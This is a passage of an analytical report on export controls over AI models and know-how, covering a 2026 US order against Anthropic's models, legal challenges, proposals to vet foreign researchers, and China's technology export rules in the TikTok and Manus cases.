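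The restriction on staff was also probably the most self-defeating part of the order. Officials wanted Anthropic to repair Fable 5's safeguards quickly, but Rozenshtein warned at the time that barring foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed for the repair. The second letter did not fully solve this. According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign staff return to Mythos 5 on 26 June but did not address Fable 5. Read literally, the two letters allowed a British engineer to work for the next four days with Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not with Fable 5, whose safeguards the government wanted fixed.

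BIS had previously deliberately spared such employees in its chip rules and its control on weights, but the department's June 2026 letter expressly covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models, and that industry opposition kept the idea out of the President's 2 June executive order on AI. Ten days after that order, the letter imposed much the same bar at one company.

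The labs have a lot at stake because they depend on people from abroad. A study cited by Just Security found that, as of July 2023, about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or had studied abroad. Many of them have since become citizens or permanent residents, and a letter like this one would not affect them. Those still on temporary visas could lose access to the models they work on within one evening, with no date set for restoring it.

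The order did not restrict what Anthropic's foreign staff could learn about training. It named the models but not the methods used to train them, so a colleague could still explain to a British engineer how Anthropic had trained Fable 5, including the unpublished parts. The engineer could not use Fable 5 herself, even for routine work. For a government worried about foreign rivals, restricting the methods would have made more sense, since they would help with every later model. But Lutnick was responding to a report about hacking, not to a leak of methods.

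Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading of the letter, foreign employees who develop or maintain a lab's AI infrastructure might also need licences. The letter does not clearly go that far, but the department could easily close that gap by adding "and technology for their development" to a future letter. Under ordinary deemed-export rules, that restriction would be easier to defend than a ban on customers, because explaining a secret training method actually reveals it.

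### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Anthropic disputed the order in public but did not challenge it in court. It was already suing the government because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk in March, after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, asked a federal court in Washington, DC, to set the order aside and said it would also seek a preliminary order blocking its enforcement. The company makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

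Its main argument was that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest". A practical reason for such a broad argument is that ECRA exempts the department's export decisions from most of the ordinary law on reviewing federal agencies. A challenger therefore has to argue that the department lacked the power to make the decision or violated the Constitution, not just that the decision was hasty or badly explained.

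Legion also relied on the Berman Amendment, arguing that the models and their answers are informational materials. The amendment is part of IEEPA, which the department had not cited, but Congress applied the same limit to controls under ECRA section 4817. A court would still have to decide whether an answer a model writes on request is more like a book or a service. The Treasury's exclusion of made-to-order works would count against Legion, because an answer from Fable 5 does not exist until a customer asks for it.

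Finally, Legion invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before the executive branch claims a power of great economic or political importance. Rasser writes that the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February decision striking down the administration's emergency tariffs. Legion could point out that the House had passed a bill to grant authority over remote access and that the Senate had not. The government could answer that Congress has clearly delegated export control to the executive, and that a letter to one company is minor compared with a tariff on most of the world's trade. Legion could reply that the department's theory would let it send the same letter to any company that offers software online.

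The department lifted the controls a week after Legion filed, so a court had no order left to block. There appears to be no reported ruling on Legion's arguments. A judge would probably have considered the case moot unless Legion could show that the department was likely to do the same to it again.

### What officials have said about using the power again

Just Security stresses that the June settlement concerned only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the department could take similar action against a future model from any lab. R Street argues that an order of this kind, once used, becomes a tool for later administrations. It also objects that GPT-5.5 could produce the same results without attracting any control. Given the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, that difference in treatment made the order look like punishment to some observers. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reinforced that impression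 by responding to the order with a celebration of his own department's earlier break with the company.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made the threat explicit in October. He promised to use export controls and other executive powers to check companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Michael is a vice chair of the White House's AI task force and handles its relations with the labs. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) gives Michael's account of the events in June, in which Anthropic refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours.

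Michael's comments weaken the legal case for the original order. Section 744.22(b) is about the risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence, and a company's unwillingness to cooperate with Washington is not evidence of that risk. If the department sends another letter, the company that receives it could quote him in court. He also cited past limits on exporting encryption, but they are a weak precedent because the government loosened them after losing to Bernstein.

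Labs may cooperate with the government without receiving a letter. On 26 June, the day Lutnick wrote to Anthropic for the second time, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners. Nobody outside the company can say how much the order against Anthropic influenced that decision.

Anthropic does not object to the government having the power to stop a release. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued that officials should be able to block a dangerous model after an outside assessment, with protections against favouritism. Rasser proposes a new agency that could review an urgent threat and impose a temporary fix within 72 hours. It would then have 30 days to issue a written decision that a court could review. Such an agency would have given officials another option on 12 June besides leaving Fable 5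 alone or making Anthropic shut it down. Congress would have to pass a law to create the agency, while officials can issue another letter with just a signature.

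## Proposals to license or vet foreign researchers at AI labs

The June 2026 order did not restrict what Anthropic's foreign engineers could learn about training. BIS could impose such a restriction by adding unpublished training methods to its control list. A lab might then need permission to explain a listed method to many of its own researchers. The number would depend largely on the exemptions BIS wrote into the entry.

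### The September 2024 rule as a template

BIS included exemptions of this kind when it introduced controls on quantum computers and gate-all-around transistor technology on 6 September 2024. Gate-all-around transistors are used in the most advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. BIS said it wanted to see who was receiving the technology without disrupting research already under way.

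For the transistor technology, BIS applied different rules to a company's foreign staff depending on their start date and nationality. Most employees and contractors already there on 6 September needed no licence. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that this exemption excluded people from certain groups of countries, including China and Russia. Those people could keep their access under a general licence, which a company can use without applying if it meets the conditions. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs notes that the general licence also covered future versions of the same technology. According to Orrick's *U.S. Joins Allies to Impose Export Controls on Quantum Computing* (2024), anyone hired later needed an individual licence, whatever their nationality. BIS's licence exceptions could still help people from some friendly countries.

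BIS was more lenient with quantum technology. Miller & Chevalier explain that its general licence allowed certain releases to people from China and the other countries in those groups, and Orrick gives the September cut-off only for transistors. A company could therefore hire a Chinese physicist in 2025 and show her some controlled quantum technology without applying for a licence. It had to send BIS a report every year, and according to Wilson Sonsini, the general licence also required termination reports.

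If BIS listed certain training methods on 1 March 2027 and copied the exemption terms it uses for transistors, a Chinese researcher already working on those methods at a lab could continue to learn about them, and the lab would report on her once a year. But if she moved to a rival lab in April, her new employer would need a licence because it did not employ her on 1 March. A start-up founded in May would have no exempt staff. The exemption would therefore tie foreign researchers to the large labs that already employ them. Lawyers would also have to decide when a training method has changed too much to count as a new version of the old one, and labs may replace much of a method within a year.

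The quantum terms would avoid most of these problems, but they would do little to keep methods from anyone a lab chose to hire. BIS would mainly get a list of names. The list could still be useful if the reports covered departures, because officials would learn when someone who knew a lab's best methods had left.

### How long a licence takes

As of April 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed no separate statistics on deemed-export licences more recent than those for 2018 to 2022. The best figure by nationality is from 2020, when BIS denied 3 of 482 licences to release technology to Chinese nationals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022).

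A refusal rate below 1 per cent makes the process look easier than it is, because companies have little reason to apply when they expect a refusal, and BIS can return an application without deciding it. For ordinary exports to China between 2018 and 2022, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calculated an approval rate above 90 per cent when it excluded returned applications and 73 per cent when it included them.

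Waiting times are available only for all export licences combined. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* gives an average of 38 days for 37,943 applications, of which BIS approved 85 per cent, returned 13 per cent and denied 2 per cent. The BIS *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* gives an average of 62 days for about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025, and 60 days for the year before. Applications involving China take longer. In fiscal 2022 they averaged about 77 days, compared with about 40 days for all applications, Shepardson reported for Reuters.

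BIS points out that 62 days is well within the 90-day legal benchmark and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed its work. In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators blamed the agency's leadership and the loss of roughly 20 per cent of the Commerce Department's staff. The official average also covers only completed applications, so it omits any that are stuck. When the US-China Business Council surveyed 31 companies that July, two thirds had licences that had been pending for at least three months. Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, reports that 35 per cent complained of delays to deemed-export licences. Some described unjustified rejections and trouble recruiting foreign nationals. The sample is small, and the council represents companies that want easier trade with China, but the complaint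 is not new. During the first Trump administration, chipmakers including Intel and Qualcomm waited six to eight months for licences for Chinese hires and lost candidates as a result, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised by Lin.

BIS might be able to handle the number of applications from AI labs. Each covers one person, so if the leading labs together hired 1,000 foreign researchers a year, BIS would get 1,000 more applications. That is twice as many as it decided for Chinese nationals across all industries in 2020, but only about 3 per cent of its total in 2025. The delay would do more harm than the number of applications, because a lab must keep a new researcher away from the controlled work until BIS grants the licence. Someone who waits six months could miss the training of an entire model.

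### How many researchers would need one

To estimate the effect of these proposals, BIS would need to know how many of the labs' employees are foreign persons. The labs do not publish this number, and the available studies do not measure it. In 2023, CSET counted 70 per cent of leading researchers as born or educated abroad, but that figure includes naturalised citizens and Americans with foreign degrees, who are not foreign persons under the export rules.

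The usual source on researchers from China is the Global AI Talent Tracker by the think tank MacroPolo. It sampled researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, and used the country of a person's first degree as a stand-in for nationality. Among the leading researchers at American institutions, 38 per cent had a first degree from China and 37 per cent from the United States. Just Security attributes the same 38 per cent to a different group, everyone who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences, and says the share was 29 per cent five years earlier.

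Most of these researchers seem to stay in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one in 2025. Many people get a green card in that time, after which a licence rule no longer affects them. But the United States limits how many employment-based green cards go to people born in any one country, so Chinese and Indian researchers often wait years longer than French or Korean ones. A licence rule would affect them for longer even if it never mentioned nationality.

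### Insiders and foreign pressure

One argument for licensing is that a hacker may get a copy of a lab's code, but a senior researcher can also explain which parts matter and what the team tried first. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese citizens to support state intelligence work. A Chinese researcher in San Francisco may not want to help but still find it hard to refuse an official who has just visited her parents in Shanghai.

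AI labs are recruiting from American intelligence agencies to counter state espionage, Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. The article quotes the chief executive of the security company Strider, who thinks spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. But a lab whose best method is stolen suffers only part of the resulting harm, so labs may spend too little on security. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the federal government should not leave lab security to private business decisions.

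The Commerce Department's inspector general made a similar argument about chips. BIS had left deemed exports out of its October 2022 chip controls because it and other agencies thought that licensing them could damage American innovation. Scott (2023), in *Excluding Deemed Exports and Reexports from 15 C.F.R. § 742.6(a)(6)*, objected that BIS was relying partly on companies' own systems for tracking access without checking whether those systems worked. A licence application would have let officials assess each person. Scott accepted that the agencies had weighed the risk, and asked BIS to consider a plan for reducing the risk but did not ask it to end the exemption.

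Licensing would give the government information and let it attach conditions, such as limits on which files a researcher may open. Judging by the figures from 2020, it would probably exclude few people. It would also miss some of the people it is meant for. A green card would exempt a researcher with parents in Shanghai, even though the Chinese government could still put pressure on the parents. Foreign governments also recruit American citizens. In 2022, a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen who had worked at Twitter, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia.

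### Losing researchers to rivals

Opponents of licensing worry that it would drive away people the United States needs. In surveys cited by Zwetsloot (2021), about 60 per cent of advanced science and engineering talent abroad would consider moving to the United States, compared with around 10 per cent for China. Those surveys are old, and the gap may have narrowed. China now actively recruits researchers through programmes such as Qiming, including top researchers with no ties to the country. Cuts to American research funding are also giving scientists reasons to leave, according to a statement published by the Federation of American Scientists.

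Foreign researchers who already work at a lab are a harder problem than those who never come, because they know its methods. If a new rule bars them from the interesting work, some will look for a job elsewhere. The EAR would still forbid them to take listed methods to Beijing without a licence, but anyone who moved there would still remember what they had learned. The United States made this mistake with Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. It revoked his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties, held him in the country for five years, and then let him go to China, where he led the development of its missiles.

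A licensing rule would also encourage discrimination. For many kinds of work visa, employers already have to certify on the petition whether the worker will need an export licence. In *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk*, Upadhyay (2026) warns them not to treat this as a formality, because a violation of the EAR can cost a company about $374,000 or more, and a wilful one can bring 20 years in prison. Upadhyay already counts "certain AI model training parameters" among the things that may need a licence, although no list entry covers them as such. A cautious manager who reads such advice may prefer the American candidate.

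Under US law, an employer may not use export rules as a pretext for rejecting a green card holder or a refugee, since those rules treat both like citizens. Nor may it reject people because of their ethnic or national origin. But the ban on discrimination by citizenship status does not protect people on temporary visas. If a lab hires someone else because an export licence would take too long, the rejected candidate may never find out why.

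Many Chinese scientists remember the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme of the first Trump administration. According to C4ISRNET (2026), it charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud, then dropped nearly all the charges. The programme involved prosecutions rather than licences, but it affects how people would interpret a new form asking about their contacts in China.

### Vetting people according to their access

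In July 2026, Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel proposed in Just Security that each AI lab write a technology control plan, as an alternative to barring foreign researchers or leaving the risk unaddressed. The plan would set out who may see controlled technology and how the company keeps it from everyone else. Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have used such plans for decades. BIS looks for six elements in them: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

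Khawam and Schnabel would match the screening to the harm a person's access could do:

- For most foreign employees, the lab would check only their immigration status and whether they appear on a government list of restricted people.
- Those who query unreleased models, or test models for abilities related to hacking or weapons of mass destruction, would also face a review of their "substantive contacts" with certain countries. It would cover regular travel, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business ties.
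- The few who could copy model weights or disable a model's safeguards would go through something close to a security clearance, with a detailed questionnaire, questions about foreign influence and money troubles, and continuing checks.

The contacts test comes from the State Department's arms rules, under which nationality alone does not always rule out access to weapons data. Khawam and Schnabel also want labs to log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. In other industries, it is enough to record who opened which file, but a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file.

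State privacy law makes it harder for labs to vet candidates. If a California employer hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate, it generally has to describe the inquiry, get written permission and let the candidate request the report. A company that suspects a candidate of working for a foreign service will not want to do that. Khawam and Schnabel think National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 offers a way around this. The memorandum, issued a week before the letter to Anthropic, tells the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies, and it mentions help with personnel vetting. The government could keep the sensitive evidence and give the lab only a recommendation. Khawam and Schnabel also suggest that Congress could override the state procedures for a narrow set of jobs.

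That would protect intelligence sources, but a researcher could not correct a mistake, such as being confused with someone of the same name. The Pentagon plans to use AI to check the China ties of professors it funds, and C4ISRNET reports that intelligence veterans and academics fear the software will also make mistakes, by misreading when a research partnership took place and what kind it was. David Cattler, who ran the agency that screens people for security clearances until September 2025, said such tools should support human analysts, who can judge context and intent.

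Screening researchers by their contacts is fairer than screening them by nationality because a Chinese citizen can pass. It would still burden people with family in China most, since a weekly call to a parent there is continuing contact with a Chinese national. A sensible reviewer would discount such calls, but they are also how the pressure that officials worry about would reach the researcher.

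The proposal suits training know-how less well than weights. Khawam and Schnabel based their tiers on unreleased models, dangerous tests, weights and safeguards. Someone who designs tasks for reinforcement learning may never need to copy the weights, yet her knowledge may be the lab's most valuable asset. If the lab put everyone with such knowledge in the top tier, much of its research staff would need something close to a security clearance, and the burden would no longer be limited to what Khawam and Schnabel call "a small set of roles".

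Vetting would not replace licences. If BIS listed a training method and required a licence for China, a Chinese researcher would need one even after passing every check, because the existing exceptions for partner countries do not cover Chinese nationals. The arms rules are stricter, with a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals. Khawam and Schnabel accept that labs may have to keep such employees out of certain weapons-related tests. BIS could combine the two approaches with a general licence, like the one for quantum technology, for researchers who have passed an agreed level of vetting. Labs would then not have to wait for individual licences, and officials would have more information than a list of names.

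### Japan and Britain

Japan has tried to judge researchers by their obligations to foreign governments instead of their nationality. Its older rules on sharing controlled technology inside the country mostly stopped applying once a foreigner had taken a job in Japan or lived there for six months. Since 1 May 2022, the trade ministry has also required a licence to share such technology with residents who are under strong foreign influence. Three things count as strong influence: an employment or similar contract with a foreign government or company, large payments from a foreign government (for example, a quarter or more of a person's yearly income), and acting in Japan on a foreign government's instructions.

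Japan's test applies to Japanese citizens too, so it could cover a Tokyo professor on a Chinese talent programme but not a Chinese colleague who works only for the university. American rules would cover the colleague but not the professor, at least for technology that needs a licence for China. But employers in Japan depend heavily on what people declare about themselves, and an agent will not declare a secret payment. A threat to a researcher's family would also be hard to fit into the three categories unless the researcher had begun to follow instructions.

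Under Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which began in 2007, many foreign students need a certificate from the Foreign Office before they can get a visa for postgraduate study in sensitive subjects. The government extended the scheme to many visiting and employed researchers in 2021. It exempts citizens of the European Union, the United States, Japan and several other friendly countries. The sensitive subjects include computer science, so the scheme already covers some people who will go on to train AI models.

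Because the certificate comes before the visa, a British university does not have to keep a new researcher off her project while officials decide. But officials assess her planned research and her record at that point, so they can predict little about what she will learn five years later, after she has left for an AI lab in London.

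## China's technology export list and the sale of AI companies

China's main control on civilian know-how applies when technology leaves China, whoever receives it, whereas the American, Japanese and British rules on researchers mostly concern who may learn something inside the country. To decide what needs permission, Chinese officials use the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export (the Catalogue), which the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issues with the Ministry of Science and Technology. For AI, the Catalogue has mattered most when Americans wanted to buy a business built on Chinese technology.

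### How the Catalogue works

China's Foreign Trade Law lets the government ban or restrict technology exports, and regulations in force since January 2002 set out the procedure. The original English text, WIPO's *Regulations on Technology Import and Export Administration*, defines a technology export as a transfer from inside China to outside it through trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation. This includes selling technical secrets and providing technical services. A Chinese lab would therefore be exporting technology if it sold its training recipe to a company in Singapore, and probably also if it advised that company on a training run.

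Under China's rules, licensing a patent to a foreigner is an export even if anyone can read the patent, according to CTILS's *FAQs regarding China Technology Import and Export Control* (2025), a guide by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons. The rules apply to technology transferred through trade, investment or cooperation, so they do not clearly cover a lab that posts a paper online for free. The American rules exclude published information altogether.

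The July 2025 version of the list, translated in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), has 23 prohibited entries, which nobody may export, and 109 restricted ones, which need a licence. The prohibited entries include rare-earth refining, the encryption used by China's BeiDou navigation satellites, recipes for traditional calligraphy paper, and the acupuncture points for anaesthesia in brain surgery.

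Companies can freely export technology that is not on China's list, but they must register the contract within 60 days, and they need the registration certificate to deal with banks, customs and the tax authorities. By contrast, an American lab can sell an EAR99 training recipe abroad without notifying the authorities.

Each entry has a code, a name and one or more "control points", which define how much of the technology the entry covers. The AI technologies come under 086501X, "information processing technology". The 08 is the year the technology joined the list, 65 is the software industry, 01 is the entry's place within that industry, and X stands for *xiànzhì*, or restricted; prohibited entries end in J, for *jìnzhǐ*. Some control points contain a measurable limit. Technology for translating Chinese into foreign languages, for example, needs a licence only if it scores above 4.5 out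 of 5 on a machine-translation test. Others consist only of a phrase, such as "vulnerability discovery and mining technology", and officials decide what it means. In disputed cases, officials may call a technical review meeting and ask the exporter how the export would affect Chinese industry.

The licence procedure has four steps:

1. The exporter applies to the provincial commerce department, which reviews the application with its science and technology counterpart and has 30 working days to decide.
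2. If the department approves, it issues a letter of intent, typically valid for up to three years. Only now may the exporter begin substantive negotiations with the foreign party.
3. The two sides sign a contract and the exporter applies for the licence itself. Officials have 15 working days to examine the contract.
4. The contract takes effect on the day they issue the licence.

Exporters normally apply to BIS once they know what they want to send and to whom. Chinese officials get involved before the parties start negotiating, and can send them back to the first step if the core terms change later. The King & Wood Mallesons lawyers describe one case in which officials asked the parties to replace a neutral country's law with Chinese law as their contract's governing law.

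An exporter that skips these steps risks a fine of up to five times the illegal gains, the loss of its foreign trade licence, and prosecution. Jing, Li and colleagues, also of King & Wood Mallesons, wrote in 2020 that individuals could face up to 15 years in prison if prosecutors treated the export as smuggling.

### The separate lists for dual-use items

China also has two dual-use export control lists, which the government uses to stop weapons spreading and to protect its military position, whereas the Catalogue is mainly meant to keep China's technology competitive. An exporter of a dual-use technology applies for a licence under the Export Control Law of 2020 and usually has to declare who will use the technology and for what.

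The two systems also define an export differently. Jing and colleagues compared the Catalogue with the July 2020 draft of the Export Control Law, which covered any provision of a controlled technology to a foreign person, including disclosure outside a business deal. This is close to an American deemed export. Under the regulations behind the Catalogue, a technology is exported only if it is transferred out of China. A lab in Hangzhou could apparently explain a restricted method to a Canadian employee there without exporting it under the Catalogue, but it would need a licence to sell the method to a company in Toronto.

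The boundary between the Catalogue and the dual-use rules is unclear for technologies with both civilian and military uses. Jing and colleagues give the example of third-generation nuclear power units, whose design is in the Catalogue but might also fall under the nuclear dual-use rules. Advanced AI could raise the same problem.

### The AI entries in July 2025

Entry 086501X has 18 control points. Several date from an earlier era of computing, such as the design of controllers for displaying Chinese characters. Seven cover what people would now call AI. The revision of 28 August 2020 added four of these, and CSET's *Revisions to the Content of the Catalog of Prohibited or Restricted* lists that revision's additions to the entry.

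| Control point | Technology restricted in July 2025 | Added in August 2020? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Translation from Chinese into foreign languages, above the test score | No |
| 7 | Processing of ethnic minority languages | No |
| 8 | Speech recognition for Chinese and minority languages | No |
| 15 | Speech synthesis for Chinese and minority languages | Yes, for any language |
| 16 | AI interactive interfaces for Chinese and minority languages | Yes, for any language |
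| 17 | Automatic exam grading for Chinese and minority languages | Yes, including English exams |
| 18 | Personalised recommendation based on data analysis | Yes, in a shorter form |

The 2020 revision also added software that scores a person's pronunciation, which is no longer on the list. The July 2025 revision mostly concerned batteries and lithium and did not change the AI points, so the ministries must have narrowed them by December 2023, when they last published the full text.

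Because of the language limit, a company that sells an English-speaking voice assistant abroad does not need a licence under points 15 or 16, even if the assistant is better than any Chinese-speaking one. None of the seven points mentions large language models or how to train them.

Point 18 comes closest to describing training know-how. It lists methods for learning a user's preferences, modelling the features of content, matching the two, and running the calculations across many machines, all "based on continuous training and optimization with massive data". But it covers these methods only when they are used to make recommendations.

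Two older entries could matter more to an AI lab. They restrict parallel-processing technology and software for supercomputers that perform at least 97 trillion operations per second. A single Nvidia H100 chip exceeds that at the precision labs commonly use for training, so a strict official could apply the entries to know-how for running any serious AI cluster. The drafters probably had the government's scientific supercomputers in mind, and there seems to be no public case of this reading.

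### TikTok's algorithm

The success of TikTok, a short-video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, depends heavily on the algorithm that chooses each user's next video. In August 2020, the first Trump administration ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. Two weeks later, the ministries revised the Catalogue for the first time in 12 years and added personalised recommendation.

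The next day, the state news agency Xinhua quoted Cui Fan, a trade law professor in Beijing, as saying that the points on recommendation and AI interfaces might involve ByteDance's technology. MOFCOM denied that the revision targeted any particular firm, according to CGTN's *Revised list of banned tech export items does not target any specific firm* (2020). The denial has some support, since the ministry had asked for comments on a revision in July 2018, long before the sale order, and most of the 53 entries changed in the final version had nothing to do with video apps. Still, CSET's translator took Xinhua's decision to publish Cui's remarks as a sign that the leadership was moving towards blocking the sale while keeping some deniability. Officials may well have used a revision that was already under way.

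ByteDance now needed permission to sell the restricted technology. It was already in talks with American buyers, but the regulations forbid substantive negotiations over a restricted technology until officials issue a letter of intent. The two reviews could take 45 working days, or nine weeks, even if both ended in approval, and the American election was less than ten weeks away. Fortune (2020) reported that a final deal would probably come after the vote. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, was reconsidering his options, according to the same report, and in the end he did not sell.

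Congress tried again in 2024 with a law that required ByteDance to give up control of TikTok in the United States or face a ban there, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. By then the Catalogue gave Beijing a legal basis for taking part in the negotiations. After talks in Madrid that September, Wang Jingtao, a deputy head of China's internet regulator, said the two governments had agreed to settle the matter partly by licensing the algorithm, and that China would review the technology export under its own laws, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold candid, constructive talks on trade, TikTok* (2025).

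President Trump's order of 25 September put a new joint venture in charge of operating TikTok's algorithm and assigned "trusted security partners" to retrain and monitor any recommendation model that used American data. The Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group, argued that the only way to satisfy both governments was for Beijing to approve the algorithm's export and for the Americans to run it.

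The companies set up the joint venture on 22 January 2026. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, and investors including Oracle, Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi firm MGX took the rest, according to MLex's *TikTok sets up USDS joint venture under Trump executive order* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the venture will retrain the algorithm using only American data. The announcement did not make clear who owns the algorithm, but Trivium China (2026), a consultancy, cites a December memo in which TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, told staff that ByteDance would keep the intellectual property and license it to the venture for a fee.

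Retraining gives the venture its own model, but its engineers may still not know why ByteDance designed the system as it did or how to improve it. Before the deal closed, the Internet Governance Project asked whether the licence would include help from ByteDance's engineers in China, and whether the service could stay as good without them. If the service does need them, Beijing will keep some influence, because their advice would be a technical service crossing the border.

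### Meta's purchase of Manus

Chinese officials had a control point on the export list that clearly described the TikTok technology the Americans wanted, but none that so clearly described Manus, an AI agent that can research a market or code an app with little supervision.

Manus began in China, where its founder, Xiao Hong, set up Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology in April 2022. Engineers there reportedly built the early version. A Singapore company with a similar name followed around 2023. Manus launched in March 2025 and soon raised $75 million in a round led by the American venture capital firm Benchmark. In mid-2025, the company moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. On 29 December it announced that it was joining Meta, in a deal that press reports valued at $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

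Meta, an American company, was buying Manus, which was Singaporean on paper. Cui Fan, the professor from the TikTok affair, called on his blog for an investigation into whether the deal had broken China's technology export rules. On 8 January 2026, MOFCOM's spokesman He Yadong said the ministry would assess the purchase under the laws on export control, technology import and export, and outbound investment. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal* translates his statement and cites a Financial Times report that officials were asking whether Manus had needed an export licence to move its staff and technology to Singapore.

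That would have been a hard case to make from the Catalogue. A Chinese disputes lawyer points out in an analysis published by Chambers that the control points on speech and AI interfaces cover only technology designed for Chinese and minority languages, and that public material does not show that Manus's technology fits them. It is also unclear whether engineers who move abroad with what they remember have transferred technology by "trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation". Officials could have argued that Manus's move was an investment because it involved an entire business, but that argument would be weaker for one engineer taking a job in Singapore.

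The government did not publicly rely on the Catalogue. On 27 April, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it. The one-line announcement gave no reasons and did not name Meta, according to ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*.

The security review suited the government better than the Catalogue did. The Foreign Investment Law covers investment in China made "directly or indirectly", and the review rules cover foreign control of companies in "key technologies" without specifying control points. The NDRC's order concerned "the Manus project" rather than shares in a particular company. The Chambers analysis suggests that the office treated the Beijing start-up, the move and the sale as one continuous project with Chinese roots. Officials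 therefore did not have to identify any method that had left the country. The parties also could not appeal, whereas exporters can challenge a licence refusal under the Catalogue in court.

*The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) gives technology export a larger role. Zhou, a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, thinks officials worried about losing Manus's algorithms, methods for coordinating several models, data and skilled staff, and saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to avoid Chinese rules. These motives are plausible, but the NDRC has confirmed none of them. Zhou says only that a licence was necessary if the technology fell into a restricted category.

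Meta had maintained that the deal was legal. By 12 June it had cut Manus's access to its systems and data, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). In August, Manus told its users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some of the data they had created since the sale. The founders are back in charge, but the company's ownership was still unsettled in September, and there was talk of the Chinese technology group Tencent becoming its largest shareholder, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026).

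The order called for a return to the situation before the investment. Meta can give back shares and delete files, but the NDRC cannot recover the know-how. The two companies had been working together for months, and any Meta engineer who learned how Manus gets an agent through a long task still knows it. The NDRC did prevent Meta from keeping the team and the product, which are probably worth more than whatever Meta's staff remember.

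### What is known about travel limits

The order to undo the sale did not mention the founders' movements. The claim that China kept them in the country comes from press reports based on unnamed sources, and the reports differ. Reuters, cited by Quartz (2026), reported that officials called Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing in March and then barred them from leaving. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had interviewed the two and advised them not to leave for the time being, which it described as guidance and not a formal ban. When asked on 2 April, MOFCOM said it was not aware of the situation.

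The difference may have meant little to the founders, since few people would travel after such advice. It matters to anyone trying to work out the rule, because advice has no published grounds or time limit and cannot be appealed.

There is less evidence about other labs. In March 2025, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and that its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding their passports. A few weeks earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. The Chinese government does not appear to have announced a travel ban for staff at DeepSeek or any other AI lab. If High-Flyer did hold the passports, it is unclear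 whether officials told it to.

China's exit and entry law lets the authorities stop citizens from leaving if their departure might endanger national security, so a formal travel ban would be possible. But the evidence supports at most that some prominent people have probably faced pressure not to travel, and it does not establish a general rule for AI researchers.

### Controlling citizens instead of foreigners

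American rules on know-how mostly restrict what foreigners may learn. A Chinese engineer who leaves a lab in San Francisco can fly home, and BIS can only forbid her to share controlled information once she is there. A government that stops its own engineers from travelling abroad does not have to define the information through control points or prove what someone said in a private conversation. A travel limit can therefore hold back the unwritten knowledge that is hardest to cover with a licence, but it does not stop engineers from sharing that knowledge by video call.

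The United States has also stopped a scientist from leaving the country, when it kept the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen from departing for five years. Its closest current rule is the ban on US-person support, which applies to Americans even when they are abroad but covers only certain kinds of help and does not stop them from leaving.

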